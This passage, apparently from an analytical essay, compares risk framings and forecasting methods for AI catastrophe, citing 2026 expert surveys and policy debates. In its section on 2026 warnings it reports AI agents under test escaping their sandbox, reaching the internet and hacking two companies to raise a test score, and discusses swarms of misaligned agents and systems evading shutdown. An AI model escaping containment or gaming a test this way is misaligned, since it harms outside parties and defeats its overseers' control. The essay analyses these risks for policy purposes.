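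Chinese officials had adopted Wucker's term years earlier. In 2017 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, warned of both black swans and grey rhinos. Wucker told Jaye that people took "grey rhino" to mean that a crackdown on financial speculation was coming, and that shares in smaller companies immediately fell nearly 5 per cent. She thought the government was also using the term to prepare the public for hard decisions.

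The competition Ding described is closest to a meta-rhino in Wucker's classification, because it makes other AI dangers harder to handle. It is also easy to observe. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and finds no meaningful regulation of either.

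Business writers have mostly applied the term to work. Kelly Monahan, head of research at the freelancing platform Upwork, consulted more than 20 experts about AI and employment. In *We asked the world's leading experts and employers*, which does not discuss catastrophe, Monahan (2024) concluded that employers faced several grey rhinos, including AI, remote work, falling real wages and young workers' new expectations. Upwork also found that 36 per cent of business leaders did not expect generative AI to disrupt their workforce, while 52 per cent did and were beginning to plan for it.

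The World Economic Forum's 2024 article *5 strategies to activate your agency and stay relevant* lists disinformation and the need to retrain workers as grey rhinos. It lists AGI, superintelligence beyond human control and extreme failures of interacting AI systems as black swans. It also includes "black elephants", obvious threats that few people will acknowledge, such as the risk that people lose the ability to make decisions as they hand more of them over to algorithms.

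This last danger resembles the slow route to AI catastrophe, which Petersen's definition of a wild card excludes. Wucker's term suits the slow route better than the fast one, because people would have years to notice the danger and put off dealing with it.

### The warnings of 2026

AI catastrophe would have a high impact by definition, so whether it is a grey rhino depends on the other conditions. The danger was visible by the summer of 2026. On 21 July, as Axios reported, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken out of their sealed environment, got onto the internet and hacked at least two other companies. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

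A week later, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They saw a "real risk" that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow AI down if that becomes necessary.

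In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for a slowdown. Amodei wanted one because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the OpenAI incident had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a disaster would still fall well short of extinction, but he expected the possible damage to grow as AI became more powerful.

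Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He also proposed that companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of AI, then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation that would add compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

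### Did anyone act?

Governments and companies responded to some extent. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and with recommending something similar to embedded evaluators. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. In November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

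David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, said of the alarm, "I think this is becoming a panic," in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested someone had "orchestrated" a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had drawn attention to the issue. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself, for example by making them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow.

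Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that Sacks also asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Any one company can slow down by itself, but it would then lose ground to the others, which is the problem the July signatories described. The companies could avoid this by slowing down together, but Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

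The charge of self-interest is harder to dismiss. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the technology critic Dave Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei warned about and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, but agrees that an unregulated race is likely to end badly. Self-interest is a good reason for people outside the industry to write the rules, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, just as Goldman Sachs's profits didn't show that the mortgage market was sound.

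It is also unclear how much action it takes before a danger no longer counts as neglected. In 2016 Wucker still ranked climate change among the top five grey rhinos, because nobody she had spoken to thought the recent Paris climate agreement was enough. By 2023 she no longer called climate change a grey rhino, according to CleanTechnica's *Climate Change No Longer A Gray Rhino Risk* (2023), so a danger can apparently lose the label while remaining a danger.

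The response to AI in 2026 seems too weak to count as more than muddling or diagnosing, two of the stages in Wucker's scheme. Her scheme would place Sacks in the denial stage, but this assumes he is wrong about the danger, since dismissing a false alarm is not denial.

### Is it probable?

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI catastrophe is, and calling it a grey rhino assumes that it is probable. The July signatories' phrase "real risk" could describe a chance of 2 per cent or 50 per cent. Wucker says that with grey rhinos the question is "not if but when", but without a time limit this doesn't distinguish them from less probable dangers. Any danger with a constant yearly chance, including Petersen's comet, will almost certainly happen eventually.

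In his November essay, Amodei denies that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and argues that the right choices could make the risks very small. This is compatible with Wucker's view, because she also thinks people can avoid the danger. Her claim must then be that disaster is probable if nobody acts, which sceptics about AI catastrophe still dispute.

Wucker's signs of a grey rhino do not settle the matter either. She expects at least some credible experts to have raised the alarm, but credible experts have also warned of many dangers that never materialised. She adds that refusing to recognise an obvious threat is part of the phenomenon. If disbelief counts as a sign of danger, Sacks's dismissal supports Amodei's case, and no amount of scepticism could count against it.

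The term "grey rhino" fits some narrower dangers better. AI agents have already broken out of a test and attacked other companies, and competition between developers is intense. More such incidents and stronger competition are likely unless someone intervenes.

### Hindsight and forgotten alarms

Disasters look obvious once they have happened, and people forget the warnings that came to nothing. Suppose 50 of 1,000 possible disasters occur, and experts had warned of 45 of those 50 but also of 285 of the other 950. Someone who studies only the 50 that occurred will find that experts warned of 90 per cent of them. Yet only 45 of the 330 warnings, about 14 per cent, came true.

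Most of Wucker's cases are disasters that happened, such as the collapse of Enron and Hurricane Katrina. Her book contains a good argument against relying on such a sample. In a business-school exercise based on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, students must decide whether to enter a car race on a cold morning. At first they have data only on races in which an engine gasket failed, and they see no clear pattern. When they add the successful races, they see that all of these took place on warmer days. Similarly, anyone judging how far to trust warnings needs data on all of them, including the false alarms.

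Wucker mentions some warnings that have not come true. For two decades, investors lost money betting that Japan's national debt would sharply reduce the value of its bonds, a bet they call the "widowmaker trade". She treats these losses as a problem of timing, but a prediction cannot be refuted if it can always come true later.

The World Economic Forum's surveys of business and political leaders are a fairer test, because they record opinions in advance. In 2007, before the financial crisis, respondents ranked a collapse in asset prices first for severity and sixth for likelihood. In 2013 a major failure of the financial system topped the list, but none occurred in the next decade.

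Wucker's best reply begins with the fact that a predicted disaster may be averted because people heeded the warning. In Greece, unlike Argentina, bankers and traders discussed the debt problem openly, and private creditors agreed to a large restructuring in 2012 that helped prevent a collapse. Someone who only counted disasters would record those warnings as false alarms. Wucker also made some predictions of her own. She wrote in her 2016 book that a much bigger global health threat than recent pandemics was a matter of when, not if, and COVID-19 arrived four years later.

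The July letter was also written before the event, so hindsight cannot have shaped it. It could still be a false or premature alarm. Amodei thinks calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Someone who heard those calls might reasonably discount the next one, even if the reasons for it were better.

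Wucker can also reply that precautions may be worthwhile even if most warnings are false. If 14 per cent of warnings come true, a precaution that would prevent the disaster is worth taking whenever it costs less than 14 per cent of the damage the disaster would cause. For AI catastrophe, that would justify heavy spending. But this argument works just as well for improbable dangers, so it doesn't depend on the high probability that was supposed to distinguish a grey rhino from a wild card.

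## Where the framings disagree on forecasting and policy

Deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster normally requires an estimate of its probability. Petersen leaves probability out of his index, Wucker assumes it is high, and Taleb thinks even an accurate figure can mislead. Taleb's main opponent on this point is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. Tetlock runs forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to give the most accurate probabilities for future events, and calls those with the best records superforecasters.

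### Why an accurate probability can mislead

In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguish yes-or-no bets from exposures whose losses vary with the size of the event. A bet that a war will kill more than a million people pays the same whether it kills two million or two hundred million, but the difference matters a great deal to the countries fighting it. They warn that using yes-or-no bets as protection against varying losses "can be disastrous".

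Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give the mathematics. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that a disaster kills more than *x* people, the expected deaths from disasters above a threshold *K* are:

*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* upwards.

The product is the threshold multiplied by the chance of crossing it. The integral adds the deaths beyond the threshold, and it can be much larger than the product when the distribution has a fat tail.

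Suppose two risks each have a 1 per cent chance of killing more than a million people, and the chance of exceeding any higher toll follows a power law. Multiplying 1 per cent by a million gives 10,000 expected deaths for each risk. Including the deaths beyond the first million raises the total to 15,000 if the exponent is 3 and to 110,000 if it is 1.1. Capping the toll at 8 billion, roughly the world's population, lowers the 110,000 to about 69,000. Even a perfect forecaster asked only whether more than a million people will die would give both risks 1 per cent, so the forecasts would not show the difference in expected deaths.

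Real exponents can be even lower. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, put the exponent for pandemic deaths below 1, which makes the average infinite unless the toll is capped. With an exponent of 0.5 and the same cap, the expected toll in the example would be about 1.8 million. Past averages are little help with such risks, because even at an exponent of about 1.13, an average needs some 100 trillion observations to be as reliable as one from 30 observations of a bell curve.

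They recommend studying the shape of the tail instead, as Dutch engineers do when they build dykes to withstand floods worse than any on record. This works for floods and pandemics because they have long historical records, which AI disasters lack.

### Tetlock's reply

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) answer in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the forecasting tournaments were never meant to measure catastrophe. The US intelligence community sponsored them to improve analysts' short-term forecasts, such as whether the Assad government in Syria would fall in 2013. The organisers chose events they considered between 10 and 90 per cent likely. Forecasts were graded by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Over four years and more than 400 questions, Tetlock's programme achieved Brier scores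 25 to 70 per cent lower than those of its competitors, including a prediction market of analysts with classified information.

Accuracy is also separate from caution. In an illustration based on earlier tournaments, superforecasters who catch half of all real dangers also raise false alarms about 16 per cent of the dangers that are not real, compared with 31 per cent for ordinary forecasters. To catch 99 per cent of real dangers, even superforecasters must accept a false-alarm rate of 90 per cent. Better forecasting eases this trade-off, but policymakers still have to choose how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing real dangers. On this view, Taleb is asking for a more sensitive alarm, which doesn't conflict with wanting a more accurate one.

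The trade-off gets much worse for rare events. If one feared danger in ten is real, a superforecaster who catches half of the real dangers will be right in about a quarter of alarms. If one in a thousand is real, only about one alarm in 320 will be right. Tetlock and his co-authors concede that their methods will probably help less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows at what point they stop helping.

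The best argument for estimating probabilities concerns which dangers deserve precaution. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo want to exclude "frivolous risk claims" by limiting precaution to systemic risks that multiply, as infections do. But someone still has to judge which claims qualify. Otherwise, as Tetlock and colleagues point out, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology, from modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. *Black Swans*, an entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, makes the general point that basing decisions on how plausible an event seems amounts to giving it a probability.

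Taleb's test does not seem able to replace forecasting for AI. Biologists can observe that a virus multiplies, but judging whether a future AI system could copy itself faster than people could shut it down requires some forecasting.

Taleb and his co-authors ask what anyone would do differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15 to 17 per cent. Tetlock and his co-authors ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1 to 10 per cent. Both examples are fair, because a tenfold change in probability should often change a decision even though a small refinement rarely does. Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe would therefore be useful even if they were only roughly right.

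### How far apart the estimates are

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters debated estimates of existential risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's figure for human extinction from AI this century as near 3 per cent, but that was the experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4 per cent, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap.

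The participants also forecast how fast AI would improve, and the institute later found that both groups had underestimated the pace. In July 2025, an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this about a 2 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and experts about 9 per cent.

The institute surveyed a newer panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median expert's answer depended on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

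| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Taleb's objection to yes-or-no questions is weaker here than for smaller disasters. A catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity would kill between about 800 million and 8 billion people, so each percentage point of probability represents between 8 million and 80 million expected deaths. That tenfold range is no wider than many disagreements about the probability. The calculation leaves out future generations and any lasting loss of control in which nobody dies.

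Smaller disasters look much more likely. The median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 70 per cent. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. An event of that size fits the "highly probable" part of Wucker's definition, while the estimates in the table fit Petersen's "low probability" better.

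Another panel's figures look far more alarming. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. With practical safety measures, five kinds still exceeded 10 per cent. But as the University of Queensland (2026) explains, the harms included financial and societal ones, such as an authoritarian takeover. The categories also overlap, so the figures should not be added together. The two panels used "catastrophe" for different things, so they do not contradict each other. Taleb and his co-authors make a similar complaint about the word "war", which can mean 200 deaths or a million.

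Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers 89 people who chose to attend a Harvard event in March 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent after the event. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers produced the widely reported figure of 5 per cent, although Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that it may have been biased towards alarm.

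Some surveys that seem to bear on the question ask about something else. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 per cent of researchers were most worried about existential risk, but a researcher could think extinction 5 per cent likely and still worry more about misuse today. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. That is a view about policy, which people could hold at 1 per cent or at 50. And when the Clark Center at the University of Chicago polled finance experts on AI risk in September 2026, it asked whether AI investment endangered the economy, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?*

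### Why a good record does not settle it

A good forecasting record may be a weak reason to trust someone's forecasts of existential risk. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe tournaments as poorly suited to such risks because feedback comes slowly and good stand-ins for the final outcome are hard to find.

Suppose one forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 1 per cent chance this century and another gives it 10 per cent. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to compare the forecasts. If the century passes safely, the evidence favours the more optimistic forecaster by 0.99 to 0.90, or only 1.1 to 1. It would take more than thirty such centuries to favour that forecaster by 20 to 1.

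Short-run questions give faster results but test different knowledge, so a forecaster who predicts AI progress well may still misjudge the danger. Someone can predict next year's AI test scores by following a trend, while the chance of catastrophe depends on whether very capable systems will obey their operators and whether people can contain those that don't.

Warnings that people heed, like those about Greece's debt, are even harder to score. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo cite the US health official Anthony Fauci, who warned in June 2020 that COVID-19 infections could reach 100,000 a day. They read his warning as a statement of what might happen without action.

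Comparisons between scenarios seem more dependable than any single estimate. An expert who exaggerates the danger will probably do so for both slow and rapid progress, so much of the error will cancel out in the comparison. The median expert thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 about five times as likely. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt.

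### One pandemic under three labels

Some of the disagreement over labels arises because people describe the same event in more or less detail. Suppose a few people with little laboratory experience use an AI model to help alter a virus. They release it at a busy airport, and it reaches forty countries before any doctor identifies it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides this kind of disaster into a hazard (a model with the relevant skills), an event (the release of the weapon) and a consequence (mass injury and death). Analysts have therefore already described the general route. Chin added in September 2025 that there were still no credible claims of AI models suggesting previously unknown ways to develop biological weapons.

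A futurist could easily list the scenario as a wild card, since it is global, disruptive and fast, and would then watch for weak signals, such as tests in which a model helps novices with laboratory work. Someone using Wucker's term, "grey rhino", would start from pandemics in general. Tetlock and his co-authors place COVID-19 on a scale from white swan to black and call it "only grayish", because microbiology textbooks had contained warnings of such a pandemic twenty years earlier.

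The label depends on how specifically the event is described, as some invented figures show. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of a pandemic that kills over a million people in the next twenty years. If one such pandemic in ten is engineered, the chance of an engineered one is 4 per cent. If half of the engineered ones depend on AI, the chance of an AI-assisted one is 2 per cent. If there are ten equally likely routes to an AI-assisted pandemic, each has a chance of 0.2 per cent. The pandemic in general could be a grey rhino, and the AI-assisted one could be a wild card. Any of the ten routes that nobody has thought of could be a black swan.

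How a risk is classified also depends on how the analyst views it. Spitz and Desbiey's *The future of risk and insurability in the era of systemic disruption* places grey rhinos under measurable risk and black swans under deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree even on what might happen. It treats another global pandemic as an intermediate case, in which people know the possible outcomes but not their likelihoods. AI's effects on society fall under deep uncertainty. An AI-assisted pandemic could therefore be an intermediate case or a deeply uncertain one, depending on whether the analyst sees it mainly as a disease or as a consequence of AI.

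The broad description matters most for deciding who should have prepared. A health ministry could not have known the virus or the date, but it could have stocked masks and planned for fast vaccine production. Calling the outbreak a black swan because nobody predicted the airport is the kind of excuse Wucker complains about. An AI developer would have less of an excuse if its own tests had shown that the model could help.

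### What each approach would pay for

Petersen favours scanning for signals and rehearsing responses. Both are fairly cheap, but they achieve little unless someone acts on the findings. Tetlock and his co-authors note that the warning signs of COVID-19 grew much stronger in the autumn of 2019 and that society suffered badly for ignoring them. They suggest that a president would be more likely to act on a briefing if the briefers had a measured record of accuracy.

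Taleb's approach favours resilience, or prohibition where the danger is ruin. Spitz and Desbiey similarly prioritise limiting the size of a harm over estimating its probability. They describe risk as a triangle of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, where reducing any one of them reduces the risk. Spare hospital beds, for example, make people less vulnerable to any new virus, including one nobody has imagined. But most of the effort to prevent extinction has to go into reducing the hazard.

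A ban can guard against even unknown routes to catastrophe, provided they all depend on the systems it covers. If nobody builds a model above a certain level of capability, nobody can misuse one in a way that regulators failed to foresee. The ban would also prevent whatever good such models could do, a loss that Kolt and Bach object to.

Wucker's approach is to act on dangers that people have already identified. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which guides developers in complying with the AI Act, does this with a list. According to Chin, it covers four systemic risks:

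- Cyber offence.
- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.
- Loss of control.
- Harmful manipulation.

The list covers the pandemic scenario, and the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test in July 2026 would fall under both cyber offence and loss of control. Naming a danger lets a regulator require something specific, such as a test of whether a model helps novices make a pathogen.

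The list's four headings leave out some of the ways AI causes harm. Chin also counts environmental and geopolitical risks as potentially catastrophic, but neither is on the list. Testing models will not reveal a race between two countries, because the race is not a property of any one model. Gradual loss of control could come under the third heading, but Chin notes that developers' tests typically deal with sudden loss of control. Every model could pass those tests while people became steadily more dependent on all of them together.

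Besides its four headings, the Code describes features that help to identify systemic risks, including high speed, cascading effects and harm that is hard to reverse. These features could cover a danger nobody had named when the headings were written. But the emphasis on speed has the same weakness as Petersen's definition, because it draws attention away from slow changes.

### Where the policies compete

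The approaches conflict most directly over funding. Tetlock and his co-authors warn that serious contingency planning quickly becomes expensive, so governments cannot prepare fully for every threat. Even rough probabilities help in setting priorities. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30 per cent if it is slow. A government that accepted either figure would have reason to give AI a large share of its catastrophe budget, though the right amount would also depend on what the money could achieve.

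The framings can also conflict over timing. Scanning encourages people to wait for clearer signals, while Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo argue that an existential risk takes the fewest resources to stop early and that uncertainty is itself a reason for caution. They give the example of a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill and gets off before the plane leaves. Prohibiting a system also rules out the controlled shocks that Jin and Lee recommend, because developers cannot learn how a system fails if nobody may build it.

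Much of the rest can work together. Forecasters can estimate the chance of near-term signs of danger, such as a model passing a test of biological skill within a year. Governments can agree in advance on how to respond if one does. Resilience protects against some of the routes to catastrophe that the test misses.

The panel's median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count towards the forecast because the models had already been released.

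Being able to slow AI development would support all three approaches. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for tools that would give society "the option to buy time" to develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Extra time would help people notice signals, build reserves and fix known flaws, even if they could not predict the exact route to catastrophe. It would help much less if companies and governments used it to put off that work.
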